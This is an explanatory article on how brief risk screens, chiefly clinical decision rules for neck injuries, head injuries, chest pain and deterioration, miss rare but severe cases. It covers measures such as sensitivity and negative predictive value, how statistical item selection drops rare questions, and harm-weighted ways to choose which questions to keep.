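# How short risk screens handle rare but severe cases

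## What a short risk screen is and how a severe case gets past it

A short risk screen is a brief set of questions or criteria for deciding which cases need a closer look. Emergency doctors use such screens to decide who gets a scan. Companies use them to decide which suppliers' security to examine, and developers of the most capable AI systems use something similar to decide which dangers to test a new model for. The closer look is expensive and most cases are harmless, so it is useful to clear the harmless ones quickly. The difficulty is the rare but severe case, which does far more harm than the average case if the screen misses it.

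The Canadian C-Spine Rule is a well-tested example. Doctors use it to decide which patients need an X-ray or other scan of the neck after a blow or a fall. *Comparison of Cervical Spine Injury Clinical Prediction Rules for Children* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. The doctor first looks for three warning signs: an age of 65 or over, a dangerous accident (such as a fall from a metre or more) and tingling in the arms or legs. A patient with any of these gets a scan. If there are none, the doctor looks for a reassuring sign that makes it safe to test the neck's movement, such as the patient having walked since the accident. The patient is then scanned unless they have such a sign and can turn their head 45 degrees to each side.

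Before the rule, doctors took many X-rays to find few injuries. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues estimated in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation* (2007) that Canadian emergency departments treat 185,000 alert and stable patients at risk of a neck injury each year, and that 0.9% of them have a fracture. To build the rule, doctors recorded 20 clinical findings on each of 8,924 patients, and the researchers kept the few findings that together identified all 151 important injuries.

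Stiell, Clement and colleagues then tested whether the rule changed what hospitals did. In *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (2009), they randomly assigned six hospitals to adopt the rule and six others to carry on as before. The share of patients imaged fell from 61.7% to 53.3% in the hospitals that adopted the rule and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% in the others. The researchers found no missed fractures among 11,824 patients. The rule may reduce imaging less elsewhere. In *Diagnostic prediction models for spinal fractures in individuals with spinal pain* (2025), Feller, Wingbermühle and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that the rule caught 99.9% of injuries but cleared only 18.8% of uninjured patients, compared with 42.5% in the group used to develop it. They rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

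### Measuring what a screen misses

Suppose a screen sorts 10,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 1,996 | 2,008 |
| Cleared | 8 | 7,984 | 7,992 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the screen flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears, here 7,984 of 9,980, or 80%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are harmless, here 7,984 of 7,992, or 99.9%.

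A manager who hears that 99.9% of cleared cases are harmless will probably feel reassured. Yet the screen has let through 8 of the 20 cases it was there to find. The negative predictive value is high mainly because danger is rare, and clearing all 10,000 cases without asking a single question would still give 99.8%. The formula shows why, with *p* for the base rate:

NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

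When the base rate *p* is tiny, the term for missed cases is close to zero, however poor the sensitivity. If the base rate were 10%, the same screen would have a negative predictive value of 94.7%, even though it would be just as good at detecting danger.

Freund and Philippon (2017), in *External validation of a clinical decision rule*, objected that tossing a coin would also have given a negative predictive value above 99% in a study of a head-injury rule, because only 9 of the 1,499 children had bleeding inside the skull. Rounding can hide misses. In *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, which covers tests for an inherited muscle-wasting disease, the negative predictive value was 100% to the nearest whole number wherever the reviewers could calculate it, even for programmes that had missed affected babies.

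Lee and colleagues applied three neck-injury rules to the records of 22,430 children, 433 of whom had an injury. The rules were the Canadian rule, NEXUS (an American rule with five criteria), and a newer rule made for children by a research network called PECARN.

| Rule | Injuries missed | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value | Missed injuries that needed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN | 29 | 93.3% | 99.8% | 19 (none surgical) |
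| Canadian | 40 | 90.8% | 99.7% | 24 (1 surgical) |
| NEXUS | 62 | 85.7% | 99.6% | 49 (7 surgical) |

The negative predictive values are almost identical, but NEXUS missed more than twice as many injuries as PECARN, and seven of those children needed an operation. The comparison probably favours PECARN, since its developers used data from these same children and the researchers had to approximate some criteria of the other two rules. The measures also give every miss the same weight, whether the child needed surgery or no treatment.

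Calculating any of these figures requires finding out what happened to the cleared cases. Lee and colleagues could calculate theirs because staff checked hospital records three to four weeks later and telephoned the families of children who had no scan on record.

### Four ways to lose a severe case

A severe case can get past a short screen in four ways:

- Somebody cut the question that would have caught it. A clinic drops the item on suicidal thoughts from its depression questionnaire, and a patient who would have answered yes goes home. The dropped question is a cut item.
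- The developers excluded cases of its kind. A doctor uses the Canadian C-Spine Rule on a 12-year-old, although the people who built it studied nobody under 16. The child is an out-of-scope case.
- The harm was not the one the developers had in mind. A patient passes a headache rule meant to find bleeding around the brain, and turns out to have meningitis. The meningitis is an untargeted outcome.
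- The screen covered the case and the harm, and cleared the case anyway. In the main NEXUS study, according to *Cervical spine clearance in pediatric trauma patients*, the criteria picked up 810 of 818 neck injuries and missed the other eight.

The headache rule is the Ottawa rule for subarachnoid haemorrhage. Chamberlain's textbook chapter on clinical decision rules repeats the developers' warning that the rule "is not an acute headache rule". The rule also has a long list of entry conditions. In the study that validated it, only 9% of more than 5,000 emergency visits for acute headache met them. A doctor who uses the rule for every bad headache will therefore be using it mostly on patients for whom it hasn't been tested.

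Out-of-scope cases and untargeted outcomes do not appear in an accuracy table, because the researchers never counted them. For example, the newborn tests look for one genetic deletion, and in three programmes a baby later fell ill with the same disease from a different genetic fault, which the test could not detect. Counting those babies put the sensitivity of the three programmes at 90%, 95% and 98%. A case missed because a question was cut may well be counted in the table, but the table will not show which question would have caught it. To find out, researchers have to give the longer form to the same people.

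A screen may also miss a larger share of the dangerous cases it covers as those cases get rarer, at least where a person has to spot the warning sign. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed a larger share of breast cancers in routine work, where about 1% of the scans showed cancer, than in a test session where cancers were common. The formula above treats sensitivity as fixed, but in practice it can fall along with the base rate, and that fall will barely affect the negative predictive value.

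### Total scores and hard stops

Whether a severe case gets through also depends on how the screen combines the answers. A total-score rule adds up points and flags any case above a cut-off. A hard-stop item is a question where one worrying answer flags the case, whatever the other answers are. Age is a hard-stop item in the Canadian C-Spine Rule, so a 70-year-old gets a scan even if they can move their neck freely.

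The HEART score, which doctors use for chest pain, is a total-score rule. According to *The Fast and the Furious* (Huis in ’t Veld, Cullen and colleagues, 2017), the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood) each earn 0, 1 or 2 points, and a total of 3 or less means low risk. A 40-year-old with an unremarkable history, a normal electrocardiogram, no risk factors and a troponin level four times the normal limit would score 2. This patient would count as low-risk even though the blood test points to heart damage.

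In an American study that Huis in 't Veld and colleagues describe, five of 1,070 patients had a heart attack despite a low-risk score, and all five had raised troponin on repeated tests. A revised version called the HEART Pathway counts a patient as low-risk only if they have a low score and two normal troponin results, three hours apart, so it would have caught all five.

Doctors often apply the hard stop themselves. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, studied 33,392 patients with low-risk scores at six emergency departments. Only 21 had the top troponin score, and doctors admitted 19 of them. Within 30 days, 42 patients had died or had a heart attack, so the negative predictive value for those outcomes was 99.9%, as in the invented table. Doctors did not catch everything, though,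 as 20 of the 30 deaths were among patients who had gone home.

The burden of a hard stop depends on how many harmless cases trigger it. In Wang and colleagues' data, admitting everyone with the top troponin score would have added two admissions in three years, while admitting everyone with any raised troponin would have added 90.

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response when a hospital patient whose condition may be worsening scores 5 or more in total, or scores the maximum 3 points on any single vital sign, whatever the total. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, tested the total score on frail older patients in Belgium and found that about 63% of the alarms at 5 points or more were false. Adding the single-sign trigger can only increase the number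 of alarms.

Support is mixed for dropping the total score and relying on single signs alone. RCGP's guidance for British general practitioners, *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, rates single-sign systems as less sensitive and less specific than total scores. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* covers one emergency department, where the single-sign system was more strongly linked to death, though neither method predicted death well.

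### Why people shorten screens

The most obvious reason to keep a risk screen short is that people do not use long ones. Chamberlain warns that a busy emergency department is unlikely to apply a rule with too many complicated variables, and the C-Spine trial gives this some support. Doctors had complied with the same group's simpler ankle and knee rules 95% and 93% of the time. In the neck trial, they filled in the form for 85.7% of the patients they sent for imaging, and read the rule correctly for 82.9% of those. Stiell and colleagues suspected that compliance was lower partly because the neck rule was more complex, though they also thought that some doctors simply wanted the scan.

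Speed also matters to both patients and hospitals. Stiell and colleagues reported that, in the study that validated the neck rule, uninjured patients spent about two hours in the department if they had no X-ray and nearly four if they had one. Many patients spend the wait strapped to a board in a rigid collar. Paramedics can spare some patients this by applying the rule themselves. JournalFeed's *Should Medics Clear C-Spine in the Field?* summarises a study in which ambulance crews used a modified version of the rule on 4,034 patients and avoided 2,583 immobilisations, but missed one of 11 important injuries.

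A shared rule should also make decisions more consistent, since the use of neck X-rays varied widely between Canadian hospitals and doctors. But a short rule is not necessarily applied consistently. NEXUS has only five criteria, yet two doctors examining the same patient agreed less often on it than on the Canadian rule (a kappa of 0.47 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The developers of the Canadian rule ran that comparison themselves. A short rule does not always reduce testing either. In *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, a similar campaign for a head-injury rule did not reduce scanning.

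A short rule can do a lot of good when it cuts needless tests. CT scans expose children to radiation that raises their lifetime risk of cancer. Lee and colleagues projected that strict use of the PECARN rule would have reduced the share of children in their study who had a neck CT from 17.2% to 6.9%, or about 2,300 fewer scans. But the rule would have missed 29 injuries, of which 19 needed a collar and none needed an operation.

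## Why shortening removes rare severe items first

Developers usually start with a long list of questions and cut it down. The Canadian neck rule, for example, was cut down from 20 clinical findings. With most methods, developers judge a question by how many cases it helps to sort correctly. A question about a rare hazard helps with very few cases, so it tends to rank near the bottom, however severe the hazard is.

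### What cutting one question costs

When a developer cuts a question, the screen loses this much sensitivity:

loss of sensitivity = *u* × *d*

Here *u* is the share of all dangerous cases that only this question can detect, and *d* is its detection rate, the share of those cases that it does detect. *u* excludes cases that another question would flag, because the screen would catch them anyway.

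Suppose, again with invented figures, that a screen has two questions and covers 100,000 cases. A common hazard is present in 5,000 of them and causes 1 unit of harm in each. A rare hazard is present in another 20 and causes 1,000 units in each. Each question targets one of the hazards, detecting 80% of the cases with that hazard and no others.

| | Both questions | Rare question cut | Common question cut |
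|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Rare cases flagged | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| Units of harm caught | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The rare cases are 20 of the 5,020 dangerous ones, or 0.4%, so missing the 80% of them that the screen used to catch lowers sensitivity by 0.3 percentage points. A developer who looks only at sensitivity will hardly notice the change. But the harm the screen catches falls by 80%, from 20,000 units to 4,000. Cutting the common question instead would remove nearly all of the sensitivity but only 20% of the harm caught.

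The loss is smaller if the questions overlap. If the common question also flagged half of the rare cases, cutting the rare question would lose 8 rare cases instead of 16, along with 36% of the harm.

Panacek, Mower and colleagues (2001), in *Test performance of the individual NEXUS low-risk clinical screening criteria*, measured the overlap between the five NEXUS criteria for neck injuries. Relias Media's *Cervical Injury* lists these as tenderness along the middle of the neck, signs of nerve damage, reduced alertness, intoxication, and a painful injury elsewhere that might distract the patient. Of the 818 injured patients, 236 met only one criterion, and each criterion was the only one met by at least eight patients. Cutting any one criterion would have lowered sensitivity from 99% to 98% at best and raised the number of missed injuries from 8 to at least 16. Among the 578 patients with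 significant injuries, the number missed would have risen from 2 to at least 7. Panacek and colleagues concluded that all five criteria had to stay.

### How a long list becomes a short one

Stepwise regression is a common way to shorten a list of questions. Regression gives each question a weight so that the weighted answers match the outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. The stepwise version adds or removes one question at a time and stops when another change would not improve the match enough. *Prognostic models for surgical-site infection in gastrointestinal surgery* reviews 23 models, 12 of which were developed using stepwise methods.

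In *Comparison of Random Forest and Stepwise Regression for Variable Selection*, Gilholm, Lister and colleagues (2025) shortened a 32-item checklist for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used records of 3,473 children from emergency departments in Queensland, 523 of whom had sepsis. Eighteen of the items applied to fewer than one child in ten. Removing items from the full list left 17, while starting with none and adding items produced a list of 15. The two items missing from the shorter version were low blood pressure, which 1% of the children had, and slow blood flow back into the skin after pressing it, which 4% had. Low blood pressure is a key sign of septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

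The accuracy figures did not reveal the difference. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen child with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen child without it. The AUC was 0.80 with 32, 17 and 15 items. Low blood pressure roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, but so few children had it that the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.8 to 5.4. A developer who kept only statistically significant items would have dropped low blood pressure, which Gilholm and colleagues say would make little clinical sense.

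Whether an item was dropped depended on how strongly it was linked to sepsis as well as how rare it was. The 17-item version included 10 of the 18 rare items and 7 of the 14 common ones. Low body temperature was rare but stayed in both versions because it raised the odds of sepsis about sevenfold. Rare items with a weaker link to sepsis were more likely to be dropped. When the researchers simulated data in which the rare items were more common, the method more often kept low blood sugar and recent trauma or surgery, both of which it had dropped before. The study counted every case of sepsis equally, so it can't show how the list would change if the worst cases counted for more.

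A decision tree splits the cases by one question, then splits each group again by another. One common method picks the question that most reduces the Gini impurity, which is the chance that, of two cases drawn at random from the same group, one is dangerous and the other harmless. In the invented example, assuming no false alarms, the common question reduces this impurity about 260 times as much as the rare one. Analysts often also set a minimum group size so that the tree does not fit chance patterns. With a minimum of 50 cases, the tree could never use the rare question, because it flags only 16.

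Combining many trees can help keep rare items. Gilholm and colleagues also tried a random forest, which averages thousands of trees and considers only a few randomly picked items at each split. The strongest items are not always among them, so rarer ones can be chosen. The forest kept 22 of the 32 items, including 14 rare ones, and had about the same AUC.

Some developers rely on experts to choose which questions to keep. *Enhanced Risk Stratification for Children and Young Adults*, a paper about leukaemia, recommends using expert knowledge to choose variables before looking at the data, because stepwise selection is unstable and biases the weights. Professionals' views of relevance shaped CAIQ-Lite, a short security questionnaire for cloud suppliers. Some developers ask experts to rate each question's relevance and keep the questions with the highest average, but an average can hide a well-informed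 minority. If nine experts have never met a hazard and rate its question 2 out of 5, while a tenth has met it and rates it 5, the average is 2.3, and a question that everyone rates 3 will replace it.

Whether experts keep rare but severe items depends largely on what the developers ask them to consider. OpenAI, for example, includes severity among its five criteria for deciding which AI risks to track. Experts can also keep a question that rarely applies when statistical selection would remove it. Sanders (2016), in *Clinical prediction rules for assisting diagnosis*, shortened a chest-pain score called EDACS but kept an item about younger patients with heart disease or several risk factors for it. The item applied to about 7% of patients and was not statistically significant, but clinicians found the score less credible without it.

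Developers may also remove questions to which almost everybody answers no, or whose answers correlate weakly with the outcome. A rare question cannot correlate strongly with the outcome, even if it never raises a false alarm. If *q* is the share of cases with a yes answer, *p* is the share that are dangerous, and every yes is correct, then:

correlation = √[*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*(1 − *q*)]

In the invented example, the correlation is 0.89 for the common question and 0.055 for the rare one. A developer who drops every question with a correlation below 0.2 will drop the rare one, even though every yes to it is correct.

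### When dropping a rare question is sound statistics

Developers have good statistical reasons to be wary of rare questions. To weight a question, a developer needs past cases with a yes answer and a known outcome. Suppose the developer of the invented screen studies 5,000 cases with the same hazard rates. The rare question will detect fewer than one case on average, and in about 45% of such studies it will detect none. In the rest, its weight will usually depend on one or two people. If everyone who answered yes turned out to be dangerous, the best-fitting weight may be infinite, in which case the software either fails to find a weight or returns an arbitrary large number.

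Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, tested how much data a prediction model needs. They drew repeated samples from the records of nearly two million British patients to predict heart and circulatory disease, and varied the number of patients with the disease for each variable in the model. With two such patients per variable, a model with 12 variables, several of them rare, produced a result in only 7 of 1,000 samples.

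Rare variables also distorted the weights of ordinary ones. Ten patients with the disease per variable, the usual rule of thumb, were enough to estimate the effect of body mass index in models without rare variables, but models with rare variables needed 20. Even with 20, the weights of the two rarest variables, an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease, were imprecise.

Dropping a rare question can therefore improve the predictions for everyone else. If developers want to keep a rare question but don't have enough data, Ogundimu and colleagues recommend a penalised method, which limits extreme weights. Penalising cannot make up for missing data, however, according to *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model*. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* reports that some statisticians advise against letting the data choose the variables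 at all, while others accept it if the sample is large and the analyst checks that the selection is stable.

Developers can keep a question on the screen even if they leave it out of the regression. A single yes to a hard-stop item flags the case, so the item needs no estimated weight. Developers still need a reason to think the answer matters, which might come from physiology, engineering or reports of individual cases. They also need to know how many false alarms the question will raise, which they can estimate from ordinary data because harmless cases are plentiful.

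### The defence of simple rules

A developer who cannot estimate the weights reliably can give every question the same weight. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that this works surprisingly well. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave them. A regression based on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 when tested on students it had not been fitted to. An equally weighted sum of the same three measures reached 0.48.

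Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely affect the ranking, whereas weights estimated from a small sample are partly noise. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights. The argument is still popular. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells an example in which researchers correctly sorted 40 of 42 couples into happy and unhappy by comparing how often each couple had sex with how often they argued. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence.

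The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends decision rules that do not add up a score, such as fast-and-frugal trees. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of questions in a fixed order, where at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. The three warning signs at the start of the Canadian neck rule work this way. Such a tree is easy to remember, and a common answer cannot outweigh a rare one.

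These arguments support simple ways of combining answers but don't settle which questions to ask. Dawes relied on experts to choose them, and quoted an earlier conclusion that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then how to add. A simple rule can include a question about a rare but severe problem, but a developer who picks a few questions by overall accuracy will probably leave it out.

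Dawes also standardised the variables first, measuring each answer in standard deviations from the average, whereas many short screens give one point for each yes. In the invented example, a yes to the rare question is 79 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 5 for the common question. Standardising would make the rare question almost a hard stop, while one point per yes would give it no more weight than any other question.

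Critics at the time objected that correlations don't account for how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, for which a good ranking is enough, and that the critics had not said how serious each mistake was. His reply is reasonable for university admissions but weaker for a risk screen, which has to flag or clear each case, and where one missed case may do a thousand times as much harm as another.

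Sanders tested simpler versions of the score on 909 patients with chest pain, 133 of whom had a heart attack or another major cardiac event. One version gave each sign equal weight, another dropped three signs that were not statistically significant, and a third did both. The AUC was 0.74 or 0.75 for every version. Sanders then set the cut-offs so that each version, used with an electrocardiogram and a blood test, would still catch about 99% of the events.

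| Version of the score | Patients cleared | Events missed | Patients without an event flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 2 | 325 |
| Equal weights | 41% | 2 | 408 |
| Three signs dropped | 42% | 1 | 399 |
| Both changes | 22% | 0 | 572 |

The simpler versions led to more testing rather than more missed events, because Sanders kept the sensitivity high. Two of the three dropped signs were also reassuring and lowered a patient's score, such as pain that gets worse when a doctor presses on the chest. So shortening a screen does not have to endanger patients if the developer is willing to flag more of them. But changing the cut-off will not help if the developer has removed the only question about a hazard.

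### Why agreement with the long form is weak evidence

Psychologists have shortened questionnaires for decades. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, argue that developers are too optimistic in assuming that a long form's validity carries over to the short one, and that short forms should have to meet high standards of validation. They do not oppose short forms altogether, as some reviewers do.

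Developers often defend a short form by showing that its results correlate with those of the long form. In the invented example, the screens with and without the rare question agree on 99,984 of 100,000 cases and correlate at 0.998, yet the shorter screen catches only a fifth of the harm. Calculating both scores from the same answers raises the correlation further, because a careless answer then affects both scores in the same way. To learn what the short form misses, developers need to compare its results with what happened to people and count the severe outcomes separately.

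### Choosing questions by the harm they prevent

Developers can instead choose questions by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Medicine has a standard formula for deciding when a risk is high enough to act on. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a dangerous case, *H* the harm of acting on a harmless one, and *p* the probability that a case is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when *p* is above this threshold:

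threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*)

In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues credit the formula to the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* sets the harm of an undetected disease at 95, a detected one at 15 and an unneeded intervention at 5. Detecting the disease therefore reduces the harm by 80, and the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 80/5), or about 6%.

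*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a separate threshold for testing, so a test is useful only when the probability of disease falls between a lower and an upper threshold. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one.

Vickers and Elkin used the same idea to score a whole screen in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, subtracts the false alarms from the dangerous cases found, after converting them to the same scale:

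net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of 100 men with a raised result on a prostate test, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood test would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer is using a threshold of 10%, which counts missing a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of 16.7%, compared with 16.4% for using the new test, so the doctor should skip the test.

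Net benefit in this form gives every dangerous case the same value. A screen for several hazards also needs a severity weight for each. A question is then worth keeping if:

*n* × *d* × *h* > *f* × *c* + *a*

On the left, *n* is the number of cases that only this question can detect, *d* is its detection rate and *h* is the harm that flagging each one prevents. On the right, *f* is the number of harmless cases that only this question flags, *c* is the cost of a closer look at each, and *a* is the total cost of asking the question.

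Suppose the rare question in the invented example wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, or about 950. If a closer look at one of these counts as a loss of 0.05 units, and asking the question counts as a loss of 0.0005 units per case, then keeping the question adds about 98 units of loss and prevents 16,000.

This calculation does not use statistical significance. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. Someone in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference is not statistically significant. Similarly, the best estimate in Queensland was that low blood pressure doubled the odds of sepsis, which is a reason to keep the question unless the false alarms do too much harm.

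### Are severity weights just guesses?

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the severity weights, so anyone can justify keeping a question by claiming that its hazard is a million times worse than the others.

Vickers and colleagues reply that doctors do not have to agree on an exact number if one option is better across the whole range of reasonable ones. In their prostate example, a urologist rules out risk thresholds for biopsy below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and above 20%, because few patients with that much risk would refuse a biopsy. Missing a cancer therefore counts as between 4 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the invented example, the rare question is worth keeping as long as flagging a rare case prevents more than about 6 units of harm, so someone who puts that harm at 10 units and someone who puts it at 10,000 would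 both keep the question.

The severity weight should also include only the harm that a closer look can prevent. There is little point in screening for even a severe hazard if nothing can be done about it. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. If a case counts as dangerous only when the harm occurs, its probability already includes the chance of that harm, so the severity weight must not include it again.

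A screen that misses fewer severe events can be worse overall, even when a missed event counts much more than a false alarm. In Sanders's study, the simplest score missed no cardiac events, while the original missed two, but the simplest score also flagged 247 more patients who had no event. Sanders treated a missed event as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, based on a published threshold of 2%. At that rate, catching two more events justifies at most 98 more false alarms, so the original score was better.

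Ranges help less with a hazard nobody has seen yet, because its probability is also a guess. Suppose it might affect anywhere from one case in 100,000 to one in 100 million, with the same severity, detection rate and burdens as the rare hazard above. Asking about it in 100,000 cases would prevent between 0.8 and 800 units of harm but impose a burden of about 98. Whether to keep the question then depends on which estimate the developer believes. Narrower wording could reduce the false alarms, but about half the burden comes from asking the question.

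## Patients a rule does not cover: children's head injuries

Developers can only show that a screen works for the kinds of case they studied, however carefully they choose its questions. The rules doctors use to decide which children with head injuries to scan illustrate what can happen in other cases, because researchers have followed up many of the children the rules don't cover.

Most children who hit their heads are fine. A CT scan quickly shows which ones are not, but it exposes them to radiation, so doctors want to scan as few children as they safely can. Three groups of researchers have written rules, known as PECARN, CATCH and CHALICE, to help doctors choose whom to scan. All three consist of hard-stop items, so one worrying answer is enough to flag a child.

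### Three rules with different entry conditions

PECARN, the American research network whose neck rule appeared earlier, has a separate rule for head injuries. In *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009) developed and first tested the rule on 42,412 children. It has six questions for children under two and six for older children. Both lists cover the child's mental state, loss of consciousness and the severity of the accident. For children under two, doctors also check for a skull fracture they can feel, swelling on the scalp anywhere but the forehead, and behaviour the parents find abnormal. For older children, they also check for vomiting, severe headache and signs of a fracture at the base of the skull.

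The PECARN rule applies only to children who arrive within 24 hours of the injury and score 14 or 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). It excludes penetrating wounds and trivial injuries, such as walking into a wall and getting a graze. It also excludes children with a bleeding disorder, a brain tumour, a neurological condition that complicates the examination, or a ventricular shunt (a tube that drains fluid from the brain).

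CATCH, from Canada, has seven questions and applies only if the child lost consciousness, lost some memory, was disoriented, vomited repeatedly or, if under two, was persistently irritable. CHALICE, from Britain, has 14 questions and applies to any child under 16 with a head injury.

Babl, Borland and colleagues, in *Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children* (2017), tested all three rules on 20,137 children under 18. The children came to ten emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand between 2011 and 2014 with head injuries of any severity. Doctors recorded the answers to every rule's questions before any scan, then treated the child as usual. Research assistants later telephoned the families of children who had not had a scan. They could not reach about one family in ten, and the researchers excluded those children. The researchers worked out afterwards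 what each rule would have recommended, so a "missed" child is one the rule would have cleared, not necessarily one a doctor sent home.

| Rule | Children it applied to | Target injuries missed | Missed injuries that needed surgery | Children without the target injury cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN | 75% | 1 of 136 | 0 | 48% |
| CATCH (its four high-risk questions) | 24.6% | 1 of 21 | 1 | 84% |
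| CHALICE | 99.5% | 31 of 401 | 2 | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable because each rule has a different target. PECARN is meant to detect "clinically important" brain injuries, defined as those that lead to death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital with damage visible on a scan. The four high-risk CATCH questions are meant to identify children who will die or need surgery or a breathing tube within a week. CHALICE's target also includes children who need no treatment but have a marked abnormality on a scan.

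### Where the serious injuries were

PECARN's result of one miss in 136 leaves out many injured children. Babl and colleagues found 280 clinically important brain injuries in the whole study, so the other 144 (51%) were in children outside PECARN's scope. The share is larger for CATCH. Of the 185 children who had its target outcome, 164 (89%) were outside its scope.

Many of the excluded children were obviously very ill, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. Babl and colleagues also compared the rules on the 18,913 children who arrived within 24 hours with a score of 13 to 15, ignoring the other entry conditions. That group had 160 important injuries, 24 more than were in PECARN's scope. Borland, Dalziel and colleagues (2019), in *Delayed presentations to emergency departments of children with head injury*, found another eight among alert children who arrived later. Subtracting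 these groups from the total gives the following breakdown.

| Group of children | Important brain injuries |
|---|---|
| Within PECARN's scope | 136 |
| Arrived within 24 hours with a score of 13 to 15, but outside PECARN's scope | 24 |
| Arrived after 24 hours with a score of 14 or 15 | 8 |
| The rest, nearly all with a score of 13 or lower | 112 |
| Total | 280 |

The rule did not cover the 112 children in the last group, but they were in little danger of going home without a scan. Scans show a brain injury in 35% of children who score 13 or less, according to *Children With Minor Blunt Head Trauma Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Nigrovic and Kuppermann, 2019). The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* (Da Dalt, Parri and colleagues, 2018) tell doctors to scan every child who scores below 14 and to use PECARN only for the others.

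That leaves 32 children, or 11% of the total, whose exclusion might have mattered. Of these, 24 arrived within a day, and PECARN's questions would have flagged all of them if a doctor had asked. The other eight arrived later, and all had at least one warning sign from the published rules.

The largest excluded group was probably the safest. Of the 4,974 children outside PECARN's scope, 3,386 had trivial injuries, defined as no signs of injury beyond cuts and grazes. These children should not have triggered any of PECARN's questions. All 24 of the injured children did trigger one, so few if any of them can have come from the trivial group.

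### Does a wider scope mean more misses?

CHALICE covered nearly every child and missed 31 injuries, whereas PECARN covered three-quarters of them and missed one. The comparison on the 18,913 children suggests that a rule does not have to give up accuracy to cover more children. With the same children and the same definition of an important injury, CHALICE still missed 12 of 160 and PECARN still missed one.

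The wording of the questions seems to explain more of the difference than the scope does. CHALICE flags falls only if they are more than 3 metres, and vomiting only after the third time. PECARN counts a fall of more than about 1.5 metres as severe (0.9 metres for children under two), and flags an older child for any vomiting. One of the children CHALICE missed was a nine-year-old boy who fell more than 1.5 metres out of a tree and needed surgery for bleeding inside the skull. None of the CHALICE questions flagged him, but several of PECARN's did.

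PECARN's wording also flagged many more children, 8,812 of the 18,913 compared with 4,166 for CHALICE. That is roughly 420 more flagged children for each additional important injury found. Not all of them need a scan, because PECARN lets doctors observe many of them for a few hours instead. CHALICE has no such option and only recommends for or against a scan. Some of CHALICE's 31 misses were also less serious, since 17 of those children had no surgery and spent less than two days in hospital, if they were admitted at all.

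Among the children it covers, CATCH missed only one, a six-year-old boy with von Willebrand disease, which stops blood from clotting properly. Bressan, Monagle and colleagues, in *Risk of traumatic intracranial haemorrhage in children with bleeding disorders* (2020), report that he arrived at hospital fully alert, two hours after falling less than a metre. (Babl and colleagues instead record that a falling object hit him.) His consciousness then deteriorated rapidly and his heart slowed. A scan showed a bleed that had pushed his brain to one side, and surgeons operated to remove the blood.

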